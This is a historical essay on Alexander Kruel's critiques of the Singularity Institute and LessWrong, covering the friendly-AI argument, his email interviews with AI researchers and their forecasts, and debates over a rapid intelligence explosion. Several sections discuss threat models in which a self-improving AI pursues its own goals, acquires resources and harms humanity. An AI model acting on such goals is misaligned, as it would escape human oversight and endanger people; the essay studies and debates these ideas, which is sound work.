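# Alexander Kruel's critiques of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2010–2014

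## The Singularity Institute's case and Kruel's first challenge, 2010

Alexander Kruel, a blogger living in Germany who posted as XiXiDu, was one of the first members of LessWrong to dispute at length its case for treating artificial intelligence (AI) as the leading danger to humanity. LessWrong is a community blog on rationality that started in 2009 around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* notes that anyone with a few points of "karma", the score that readers' votes produce, can post there without anyone else's endorsement. Members expected one another to know the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI.

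Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute took that later name in 2013 because Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion (MIRI, 2013). The institute was small. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and noted costs of about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The rest had to come from people like the readers of LessWrong, and Kruel was one of the donors.

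Kruel had referred favourably to Yudkowsky and the institute on his blog for some years. In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Kruel (2014) dated his criticism from 2010, when he came across something he "perceived to be wrong". He did not say what it was, but by August of that year Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a user called Roko, and Kruel was complaining of censorship.

### The argument for friendly AI

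The institute's case begins with human-level AI, or AI about as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The institute's supporters thought such AI was clearly possible, because brains are physical systems and engineers can in principle copy what they do. One LessWrong commenter cited an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two Oxford researchers, that the technology to emulate a whole brain in software might exist around 2030 to 2050.

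Such a machine could work on its own design. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and they would soon far surpass human ability. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; on LessWrong people also called it "foom" or a hard takeoff. A commenter with no tie to the institute, writing under Kruel's later post *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, argued that the process needs no superhuman insight to start, because an AI with the skill of a good human programmer, a faster clock and plenty of hardware would be enough.

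The machine's actions then depend on its goals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" for an AI whose design makes it benevolent, and the institute held that nobody would build one by accident. Human values are many and particular, and a programmer who leaves most of them out will build an AI that pursues other ends. Such an AI could harm people without hating them. The same commenter compared people to ants, which get stepped on because most of us don't care much about them.

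From there to a donation takes one more idea, expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. For an action *a*,

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p(i \mid a)\,u(i)$$

where *p* is the probability of outcome *i* if one takes the action and *u* is how good that outcome would be. The survival of humanity has an enormous *u*, so a small change in its probability can outweigh a certain benefit elsewhere. And hardly anyone was working on the problem. Tim Tyler, a frequent and often sceptical commenter, paraphrased Yudkowsky's pitch as a complaint that the world spent less on it than on testing lipstick.

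Not every supporter relied on all of this. Vladimir Nesov, another regular, thought the speed of AI progress hardly mattered to the conclusion, because if machines will eventually control the future, somebody has to work out what people value, whether the deadline is twenty or a thousand years away. This reasoning strengthens the case for the research but gives less support to the claim that it should come before every other cause today.

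### "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?"

Kruel put his doubts to the community in August 2010, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (SIAI stands for the institute's name). The surviving text is a revision from January 2011, when the thread had passed 500 comments. Kruel said he had improved the post without changing its conclusions. The revision explains why Yudkowsky's replies in the thread discuss exponential growth, "grey goo" (runaway nanotechnology) and the novelist Charles Stross, none of which the post now mentions.

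His main complaint was that he could not tell the institute's reasoning apart from well-made fiction. He could follow most of the individual arguments, and they supported one another, but he saw no outside support for them and called the result "a castle in the air". He considered superhuman AI a valid speculation and did not say it was impossible, or even unlikely. But he said that anyone who rests further inferences on a speculation runs up a debt "in the form of other kinds of evidence".

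One commenter, wedrifid, answered that nobody sane would destroy the world as an experiment, so evidence here had to mean sound reasoning from known physics. That is right, but it leaves open which steps the physics supports. Gwern, another regular, more usefully asked what evidence Kruel would accept. He offered the Netflix prize algorithms, which found patterns in data that people cannot work with; a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm, which needed parts that connected to nothing in order to work; and the chess program Rybka, rated 3265 against Garry Kasparov's peak of 2851, a wider gap than the one between Kasparov and a new grandmaster at 2500. Kruel said this came closer to what he wanted than anything he had heard so far, and that the institute should list its premises with references like these. He still doubted that skill at chess showed much about a machine able to overpower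 humanity.

A user called soreff supplied some evidence on the other side. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can recompile itself, but the gains run out quickly. Gwern replied that a compiler must produce code that does the same thing as before, which limits how far it can improve. Kruel's post had asked for exchanges like this, but they take up a small part of the thread.

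Kruel is partly to blame for that because of the example he chose. Quantum mechanics gives a range of possible outcomes for measuring a particle, but an observer finds only one. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the outcomes happen, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued for this interpretation at length in the Sequences. Kruel granted that it might be the only consistent interpretation without magic, but asked whether anyone could safely base further conclusions on it, as he thought the institute was doing with superhuman AI.

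The comparison was poor because rival interpretations of quantum mechanics mostly predict the same experimental results, so the choice between them depends on criteria such as simplicity. A forecast about AI, by contrast, can be proved wrong by events. The case for friendly AI also doesn't depend on many worlds. Worse, Kruel had picked the subject on which Yudkowsky felt most confident. Yudkowsky told him that the reading would show the supposed castle in the air to be "nailed down with shocking solidity", and many commenters turned to discussing quantum suicide and bomb detectors.

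### Missing reviewers and missing numbers

Kruel also objected that no outside party had examined the institute's claims. There was no peer review, "yet people are willing to donate considerable amounts of money". Yudkowsky replied that Kruel had an unrealistic picture of what it takes to make scientists read very long arguments when doing so would gain them no prestige. This is a plausible explanation for the missing reviews, but it gives a donor nothing to use in their place. The institute seems to have seen the lack of outside review as a problem too. Six months later, its staff told Karnofsky that they were pushing to publish in academic journals, and he told them that he saw little so far that he would call impressive.

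Kruel and Yudkowsky addressed different questions about probability. Kruel said he could not judge estimates nested inside other estimates, and asked what data they were based on. Yudkowsky answered that suspending judgment is not a realistic policy. He said a donor should adjust the probability itself to reflect his difficulty in judging, discount the expected utility accordingly, and give everything to whichever cause then does the most good per dollar. If one charity does three units of good per dollar and another does two, each dollar moved to the second to diversify loses a unit. Only a donor rich enough to use up the first charity's best opportunities has reason to split donations.

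Kruel accepted Yudkowsky's rule. He compared himself to someone with enough food for ten babies and a hundred to feed, who would not divide it among all hundred, and said his question was whether the babies were real or puppets. (Wedrifid pointed out that the reason for the rule was the value of the next dollar, not starving babies.) Kruel asked for the formulas and the variables. If a stranger announced a 75% chance that a particle collider would destroy the world, he wrote, he would want to know where the figure came from, and "do you have better data than me?" would not satisfy him. Kruel had the stronger argument here, because Yudkowsky's rule covers how to act on a probability one already holds and gives no reason to adopt someone else's.

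### Why was nobody else alarmed?

Kruel's remaining argument in the August post appealed to other people's behaviour. He asked why, if the danger was so great, the writer Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were not using all their influence to warn the world. He also asked why AI researchers like Marvin Minsky had not signalled their support. He thought many people knew more about these subjects than he did and were less worried.

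Yudkowsky attributed the silence to pluralistic ignorance and bystander apathy, the tendency of people in a group to read one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He added that good reasoning is very rare and that a single mistake can derail it. Others disputed that there was a silence. Vinge had given a warning in an essay that listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, and the philosopher David Chalmers had begun to write on the subject after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to one commenter, Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half and reported a stigma around the topic that kept academics away.

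Silence from people who had never looked at the argument should count for very little, and most AI researchers in 2010 probably had not looked at it. Hanson's disagreement is harder to discount, because he had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length and remained unconvinced. Karnofsky, who accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, made an observation close to Kruel's. He said that the famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored the institute, and that the people he knew personally who could best judge its arguments mostly disagreed with it. The institute's staff responded by citing Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor.

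Kruel said in the thread that he might write to some experts himself, and from 2011 he did so in a series of interviews. The first answer he posted was an anonymous academic's attack on Yudkowsky. He soon added a note that the academic might have been neither honest nor well informed.

### Had he done the reading?

Much of Yudkowsky's long reply was a reading list that included his debate with Hanson, Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, and the essays on quantum mechanics. He thought Kruel had not read enough of the key material to judge the whole case. When others pressed him to engage, he said he first needed to know whether Kruel had found the reading inadequate or had not done it.

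Several people found this inadequate. One told Yudkowsky that he had focused on one of the weaker points in the post and left the stronger ones alone. Another thought he had picked "clearly the weakest", and said that if Kruel wanted an authority he should have named Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher who reportedly thought work on general AI should wait another couple of decades. Somebody else asked whether each link in the institute's chain of reasoning was so nearly certain that the product of all the links was nearly certain too. (Five links at 90% each come to 59%.)

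Yudkowsky answered that the positive arguments were short, and that the length came from refuting bad objections. He argued that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, that most would be unfriendly, and that most intuitive ways of building a friendly one fail. He called such claims "antipredictions", because each only denies a specific guess that people had no good reason to make. His argument depends mostly on the claim about intuitive methods, though, which is a claim about engineering, and a reader could fairly ask for evidence of it. Engineers do not pick a mind at random from all the possible ones, so the proportion of unfriendly minds is little guide to what they would build until someone has shown that deliberate attempts would also fail.

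Commenters in the thread disagreed over whether critics should have to read the Sequences or the Singularity Institute should have to explain its case to them. One commenter asked whether Kruel's post amounted to more than a refusal to read the Sequences. HughRistik replied that an organisation asking for money must justify itself at several levels of detail, even if that means repeating itself a lot. Kruel complained that an answer somewhere among thousands of posts and comments "is not transparency!" The dispute over required reading continued for years after 2010.

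### What Kruel wanted published

In late October, Ben Goertzel (2010), who had long-standing ties to the institute, reconstructed the same case from an AI researcher's perspective in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was the claim that building an advanced general AI without a provably friendly design would probably end humanity. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he rejected them.

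Kruel responded on 1 November with *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. He asked the institute, or anyone who believed the Scary Idea, to set out concisely and mathematically the decision procedure that had made friendly AI their top priority. He also asked for their probability distributions and the steps that led to those numbers. He gave as models Hanson's estimate of the chance that we live in a simulation and the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's assessment of asteroid deflection.

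Kruel wanted the paper to compare AI with other existential risks and consider the downsides of slowing AI research. It was also to weigh gradual, controllable development against an intelligence explosion, and allow for an AI that was neither friendly nor hostile because it had no will to act on its own. He wanted it to address whether superior intelligence is dangerous without a technology such as advanced nanotechnology to act through, and whether anyone can prove an AI safe. It was to account for the disagreement of most AI scientists, and of people who knew the institute's views but did not share them. Finally, it was to explain what the institute expected AI researchers to do, and why.

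Two items on his list were weak. He named Bostrom as an informed dissenter, but a commenter recalled Bostrom giving roughly even odds of AI by 2100 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it came. Together these imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe, enough to make AI the most likely of the known risks. Kruel also wanted the institute to address the Fermi paradox, the absence of visible signs of alien civilisations. He reasoned that if runaway AIs were common, astronomers should see them consuming the resources of space. But the absence of such signs is equally consistent with no other civilisation having advanced far enough to build one.

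Some replies denied that the numbers could exist. One commenter said that the only probabilities available came from human intuition, and that publishing rough guesses would give opponents something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted formulas into which readers could put their own values, not figures fit for peer review. Such formulas would have helped in another exchange in the thread, where a commenter argued that a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is morally the same as killing 6.5 million people for certain. Someone replied that if the same machine also had a 0.2% chance of saving everyone, *not* switching it on would be the atrocity.

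Goertzel wrote that he too would like to see the argument laid out formally, but he expected the resulting probabilities to spread so widely that they would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency. A group of LessWrong readers in southern California said they had started a fault tree, a diagram of the ways things could go wrong, to which people could attach their own probabilities. One respondent said that, in his professional opinion, the paper Kruel wanted would not be useful, and invited him to write it himself. Kruel said he did not yet have the education to do so.

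## Kruel's interviews with AI researchers, 2011–2013

Kruel did not have the training to work out the probability of an AI catastrophe himself, so from 2011 he sent unsolicited emails to AI researchers and a few people in neighbouring fields. He asked them a fixed list of questions and published the answers of those who gave permission. He told them that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic post and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog".

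Kruel had no sampling method for choosing interviewees. When a reader asked, he said he wrote to anyone who was famous, well cited, or listed on Wikipedia, as well as people he found by searching for terms like "reinforcement learning" and people LessWrong readers suggested. He thought the suggestions protected him from the charge of picking convenient names. They also brought in people who already knew LessWrong's arguments. He interviewed Abram Demski, a doctoral student working on general AI, after a research associate of the Singularity Institute wrote that he found Demski's work on a self-improving system frightening.

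### How the questions changed

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland known for his work on self-improving programs, was one of the first to answer. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, which Kruel posted on 15 June 2011, there were five questions and none about dates. The list soon grew to seven:

- By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence", if no catastrophe halts progress?
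- How likely is human extinction as a result of "badly done AI"?
- How likely is a human-level AI to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years?
- Is it important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before building general AI?
- Do the risks from AI outweigh other risks to human survival?
- How does awareness of the risks compare with the ideal level?
- Is there a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years?

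Some researchers rejected or redefined the phrase "human-level". Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, refused to give dates because he did not think intelligence had levels. He wrote that machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and that they would never be human-level if Kruel meant an accurate copy of a human being. Peter Bentley of University College London called the phrase largely meaningless. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, instead asked when machines would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do.

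A LessWrong reader pointed out that "human-level" makes many people think of humanlike science-fiction robots, and proposed a list of abilities instead. Kruel then asked about AI "roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming". Another reader objected that this still required a machine to match people at everything at once, so Kruel added "(or better, perhaps unevenly)". Under the final wording, a machine must be at least roughly as good as humans in all four fields, but it can be far better in some of them and quite unlike humans in other respects.

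Kruel also dropped the phrase "provably friendly" from his question. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who had written a book on machine ethics, compared the demand for proof to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that it would never sin. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. In the later version, Kruel asked how important it was to research the risks beforehand, which people could answer without believing such a proof was possible.

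None of these changes fixed a defect in the extinction question. By "badly done", Kruel meant any self-modifying general AI that nobody had proved safe. Since nobody knew how to prove that, the term covered nearly every general AI that anyone was likely to build, including carefully designed ones. Kevin Korb of Monash University noticed that the question also had no time limit, and the probability that humans eventually go extinct is 1. Kruel added "within 100 years" after reading Korb's answer.

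### Who did not answer

Kruel first wrote to Marvin Minsky, whose silence he had wondered about in 2010. Minsky never replied, and neither did most of the others Kruel had approached by June 2011. His first group interview, with Hayes and two others, ended with eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One said he was a roboticist and not a futurist, another said he might be more forthcoming in a bar, and a third worked for a company whose policies ruled out taking part.

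Some of the refusals contained opinions. One expert thought the field was stuck until somebody of Newton's or Einstein's stature had a new idea, and would leave the subject to science fiction writers. Another doubted that a human-level AI would quickly improve itself, because many humans had worked on AI for a long time without producing the equivalent of even one person. One of the four anonymous replies that Kruel paraphrased under Schmidhuber's interview came from somebody who already knew the Singularity Institute and considered its people thoughtful and highly intelligent but naive about the nature of thinking.

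### The answers

The researchers disagreed about nearly everything, including whether the questions made sense. The table gives some of the answers that contained numbers. Korb, Richard Loosemore and Monica Anderson answered the list-of-abilities version, and the others answered the "human-level" version.

| Respondent | Human-level AI (10% / 50% / 90%) | Vastly superhuman within five years of that | Human extinction from AI |
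|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | "Could be very fast, could be impossible" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 (80% of jobs) | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin | In 20 / 100 / 200 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes | Not answerable | Zero | Zero |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | About 0% for an AI copied from brain recordings, otherwise hard to guess | No number |
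| Richard Loosemore | 2015 / 2020 / 2025 | Near certainty, if well designed | Rejected the premises |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 / 2026 / 2034 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Legg came closest to the institute's view. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. He considered AI the "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at 5% to 50%, but said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money for the problem, though he thought the main obstacle was cultural. But he did not think anyone could design a safe AI before knowing how a human-level one would work, and he expected the human team that built the machine, rather than the machine itself, to make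 it superhuman first.

Nilsson's estimates puzzled readers. He gave a 90% chance that machines would pass his jobs test by 2100 and a 90% chance that they would become superhuman within five years of passing it. Multiplying the two gives roughly an 80% chance of superhuman machines by early in the next century. Yet he put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.01%. These estimates are consistent only if superhuman machines almost never kill everyone, and Nilsson gave no argument for that. One reader suggested that he was thinking of automated production, where a machine fills orders for paperclips rather than trying to maximise their number. Another thought he might not expect intelligence alone to make a machine powerful.

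He still wanted more work on safety, with "little more" money at first and "vastly" more as general AI approached. That is reasonable even at his low estimate, since a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, with about seven billion people alive in 2011, amounts to an expected 700,000 deaths.

Hayes called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous". He argued that a manufactured system has no feelings towards people and no lust for power unless somebody builds them in, and he pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scholar who answers whatever he is asked. Bentley thought the only danger came from "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident", and wished that researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. The institute's argument requires only a machine whose goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, not a hostile one, so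 both men were mostly answering a threat it had not described. A reader complained of this at the time, and said that most of the respondents did not seem to know the argument. Hayes's question-answering machine partly answers the argument, since a system that pursues no goals of its own has no use for resources, but only if everyone builds that kind.

The respondents gave better reasons for their views on rapid self-improvement. William Uther, an AI researcher familiar with the theory of ideal agents, asked whether a research lab with 50 people has above-human intelligence. If it does, he asked why labs had not already produced ever smarter labs in a runaway process. If it doesn't, he was not sure AI would ever be far above human intelligence either. (The comparison may fail, one reason being that a lab cannot copy its best researcher overnight.) Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona,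 by contrast, was sure that anything able to read and understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months, but he thought that reading with understanding was still well beyond what anyone could build.

Schmidhuber put the chance of AI wiping people out at "low for the next few months". He thought rapid self-improvement likely in the coming decades, chiefly because he considered his own group's work on the Gödel machine "almost there". The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goal. He also thought attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly were doomed, because once somebody published a working recipe, many users would run it with many different goals, and the AIs best at multiplying would win. In the most popular reply on this point, a reader agreed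 with the reasoning but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish the recipe.

Researchers who expected human-level AI soon did not necessarily think it was very dangerous. Anderson, who ran a small AI company, expected it about as soon as Legg did, but put the risk at zero because he thought people could always unplug a fallible machine. Loosemore, a critic of the institute who had fallen out with Yudkowsky, expected it even sooner and thought safety was essential but "not a difficult task at all". Donald Loveland, a retired professor who had worked on automated theorem proving, thought machines that could fully replace people were probably more than a century away, but gave 95% odds that artificial minds would ultimately replace humanity. The three disagreed with different premises of the institute's argument.

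### What the sample can support

The usual summary of the series is *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. It counted 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070, respectively. Most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible.

The medians are probably too early even as a summary of Kruel's own respondents, because the 17 people without a full set of dates include many of the sceptics. Leo Pape, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, expected human-level machines to take several hundred years. John Tromp, who worked on the game of Go, said only that they would not come in his lifetime. Loveland gave two dates instead of three. Hayes and Bentley rejected the question, so they do not affect the medians at all.

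Nobody knows how many people Kruel wrote to, so nobody can calculate a response rate. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the series alongside other polls, including one of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, which had a 29% response rate and medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The agreement on the middle date is reassuring but may partly reflect shared biases, since researchers who expect success are more likely to work on general AI and perhaps more likely to answer questions about it. AI Impacts estimated that around half of Kruel's participants worked on general AI, but in the earlier summary it classified only ten of 27 that way. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compared predictions by general-AI researchers with those of other AI researchers and found that the medians differed by up to a few decades, which is large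 enough to matter for a median of 2035.

So the interviews show that some competent people held particular views, and why, but not what most AI researchers believed in 2011. They were still useful in Kruel's dispute with the institute, because he had asked in 2010 why AI researchers were not alarmed. Some were alarmed, others thought the technology was too distant to worry about, and several had not considered the institute's argument. A count of worried and unworried experts would not have distinguished the last group.

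Sources differ on when the series ended. AI Impacts thought it was "probably" 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dated the series from 2011 to 2013. The later date looks right, because editors of the LessWrong wiki added the interview with Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, after they had linked to a blog post by MIRI, a name the institute took only in 2013.

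### Did the emails do harm?

Many LessWrong members liked the series, but some feared that it would put researchers off. Carl Shulman, who had co-written the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risk, warned in a comment on Schmidhuber's interview that a short email from a stranger can convey little and has little credibility. A researcher left with a bad first impression might pay less attention to a better argument later, and Bostrom was already writing an academic book on the subject. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, thought some of the questions, particularly the one on rapid self-improvement, were loaded and would make Kruel look uninformed.

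One of Kruel's questions specified a machine running at human speed with a 100-gigabit internet connection, and respondents focused on the connection. Uther remarked that he had been online for years and was not superhuman yet. Bentley called the question silly. Kruel left the connection out of the later version of the question.

Steve Rayhawk, another reader, suspected that researchers dismissed self-improvement because they did not know the mathematical theory of ideal AI, such as AIXI, a model of an agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes. At his suggestion, Kruel added an eighth question on whether they knew this work. Others objected that it would sound like a password for insiders, and that even open-minded machine-learning researchers thought AIXI silly. The few answers gave Rayhawk's suspicion little support. Legg, who had worked on AIXI, was worried, but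 Uther also knew the theory well and concluded from it that "AI is HARD". Demski, who knew it too, estimated a risk of about 0.1% by multiplying several probabilities.

The harshest critics thought Kruel should not have written to researchers at all. One said he did not understand the institute's claims and wrote "in a style that looks crankish". Someone edited the LessWrong wiki to describe the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out", and the page later included a claim that he had taken no care over his questions. Another edit replaced that claim with a note that he had asked the community to refine the questions before he started.

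The record supports Kruel on this. He had asked for suggestions before writing to Minsky and had changed the wording repeatedly when readers found faults. He had consulted the institute by email about how to answer researchers' replies, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had listed the project among useful things for volunteers to do. Kruel said he had never claimed to represent the institute. He also saw no good alternative, because researchers had no reason to read the Sequences on a stranger's word and he was unwilling simply to trust Yudkowsky. His argument that he could not have earned more than 5,700 karma without understanding the basic ideas was weaker. A member with 18,000 replied that writing a great many grammatical comments would have been enough.

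Nobody identified a researcher whom Kruel's emails had turned against the subject, but there is some evidence that LessWrong's own commenters put people off. Kruel passed on remarks from people he had contacted. One wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Another joked that after seeing the comments he might not post anything.

### Later use, and the forecasts in 2026

People continued to use the answers after the argument over the emails had ended. Bostrom quoted from Nilsson's answers in *Superintelligence* in 2014, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, and MIRI included 27 of the respondents in a collection of AI predictions. Kruel had wanted to measure and raise awareness of the risks, but at least one institution used his work to reassure people. IIIM's *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* announced an interview with Kristinn Thórisson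 and John Laird, two researchers on general AI, and said it had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions".

In late 2026 the early forecasts look much better than the late ones, though the extinction estimates remain untested. At the end of 2011 Legg again left his own forecast unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, movement and language, within eight years. Readers later pointed to Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, as a fair match about three years late. Mathematics was one of the four abilities on Kruel's list, and in 2026 AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A guest of the podcast host Robert Wiblin found the result impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics not known to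 be related. The guest still expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model. Kruel's wording allowed for uneven ability, so such errors do not rule out that AI is near his threshold, and Legg's 2028 is now a reasonable guess. Korb's 10% chance by 2050 looks far too low, as does the same figure from Daniel Burfoot, a machine-learning researcher who answered in the comments on Schmidhuber's interview. Burfoot thought a program that could generate street scenes of Manhattan realistic enough to fool people was "impossibly distant", but image generators now do this routinely.

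## The argument against a rapid intelligence explosion, 2011–2012

While he was collecting the interviews, Kruel also wrote out his own reasons for doubting that an AI could quickly make itself far more intelligent than people. He said he had wondered from the beginning why nobody had written down the case against it. In November 2011 he condensed several entries from his personal blog into two LessWrong posts, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* and *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* In March 2012 a member called utilitymonster asked for the best compact formalisation of the argument for AI risk, and Kruel replied with *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. He named five premises that must all be true for an intelligence explosion to happen:

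- P1: Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
- P2: It is physically possible.
- P3: It is economically feasible.
- P4: It is what happens by default once somebody creates general AI.
- P5: People will develop general AI quickly.

(Four more, P6 to P9, concern whether the institute deserved donations.) Kruel did not define "fast". The omission matters because Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allowed for a climb to superintelligence lasting anywhere from seconds to years, and an explosion that takes years is much easier to believe.

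### Luck, experiment and diminishing returns

Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but if the distance to the next discovery grows faster than its reach, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. He also thought discovery depends heavily on luck. When Benoît Mandelbrot studied fractals, nobody could foresee that film-makers would use them to generate landscapes. A society makes such discoveries because many people with different aims pursue unpromising ideas at the same time, and Kruel doubted that a single AI with one simple goal would do the same.

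The example of fractals shows that nobody can tell in advance which research will pay off. But an AI that knew this would have a reason to fund some research that looks unpromising, as governments and companies do. One commenter on the November post added that innovations are more frequent where there are more scientists, better scientists and more time for research. Luck alone would not produce that pattern, and an AI could increase all three.

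Kruel also worried that intelligence might become harder and harder to improve, a possibility Shane Legg had also allowed for in his interview. Kruel asked whether a chimpanzee's brain would reach human intelligence if it ran a million times faster and, if not, why anyone should expect a sped-up human mind to exceed human intelligence.

A commenter made this argument more exact using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Laying out a circuit involves versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points), and managing a computer's memory involves a similarly hard problem about colouring graphs. Every known exact method for such problems becomes impractically slow as they grow, and most computer scientists believe that no fast one exists. An AI redesigning its own hardware and software might therefore soon reach diminishing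 returns. The commenter also listed gaps in this argument. The most important was that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones. Chip designers already use approximate solutions, so an AI that couldn't find perfect designs might still find much better ones. Kruel replied that the commenter knew far more than he did and was much better at expressing such problems.

Yudkowsky's paper, published two years after Kruel's post, is the fullest reply to this kind of doubt. He borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. For an AI, *k* is the further improvement it gets by reinvesting one unit of improvement in itself. If *k* is 0.5, an initial gain of one unit levels off at two units in total. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round of reinvestment alone yields 117 units.

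Yudkowsky stated the sceptical case fairly. Suppose an amount of work *w* improves performance by only log(*w*). Adding that improvement to the original work gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is barely larger. If *w* is 1,000, the successive results in natural logarithms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. He called this the "intelligence fizzle".

Yudkowsky's main evidence that an intelligence explosion would not fizzle out was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one would expect if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last. This is decent evidence that returns had not collapsed by the human level. It is weaker evidence about AI because, as he noted, different things are difficult for natural selection and for engineers.

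The two sides also interpreted the history of science differently. A commenter under Kruel's post observed that some universities now have more scientists than existed at any point in the nineteenth century, yet ideas as important as evolution or Maxwell's equations do not appear constantly. Yudkowsky agreed that science gains very little from extra scientists, but he mostly blamed human institutions, though he acknowledged that the sociology of science was not his field. He called the size of *k* an open problem and asked all sides to write down explicit growth curves, a request similar to one Kruel had made to the institute in 2010.

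### Waiting for the world

Kruel thought an AI would also have to wait for results from the real world. He imagined an emulated human mind that wanted to become a pick-up artist and had only an internet connection. It would need a lot of practice with people, who respond at their own speed. In the same passage, he asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess "starting with nothing but the rules". A reader suggested letting two learning programs play each other.

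DeepMind did much the same in 2017 with AlphaZero. The program began with random moves, played against itself on thousands of specialised processors, and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in about four hours. So Kruel was wrong to take the lack of such a program as a sign of a deep obstacle. His point about feedback holds up better, because a program can simulate chess perfectly from its rules and play millions of games without waiting for anybody, while drug trials can't be simulated this way. AlphaZero also did not redesign its own method of learning.

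Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that waiting for experiments or new machinery could slow an AI. He compared this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which had a neutron multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006. It doubled every two minutes, and was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still need telescope time, he wrote, but mathematicians need no apparatus, and most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. This suggests that thought is usually the scarcer resource.

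*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the fact that people increasingly use AI in AI research, and treats the time each cycle of this feedback loop takes as a pivotal and neglected quantity. It concludes that runaway growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential without running away in this sense. So AI already contributes to its own improvement with people in the loop, but an explosion over days or hours remains a conjecture.

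Kruel's doubts about P5 have been partly borne out. He expected people to reach general AI by painstakingly improving narrow expert systems, and thought gradual progress would leave time to learn from small mistakes. General-purpose models did arrive through a series of releases, each with mistakes to learn from. But they came from training large neural networks on broad data rather than improving expert systems, and the gaps between releases have been short.

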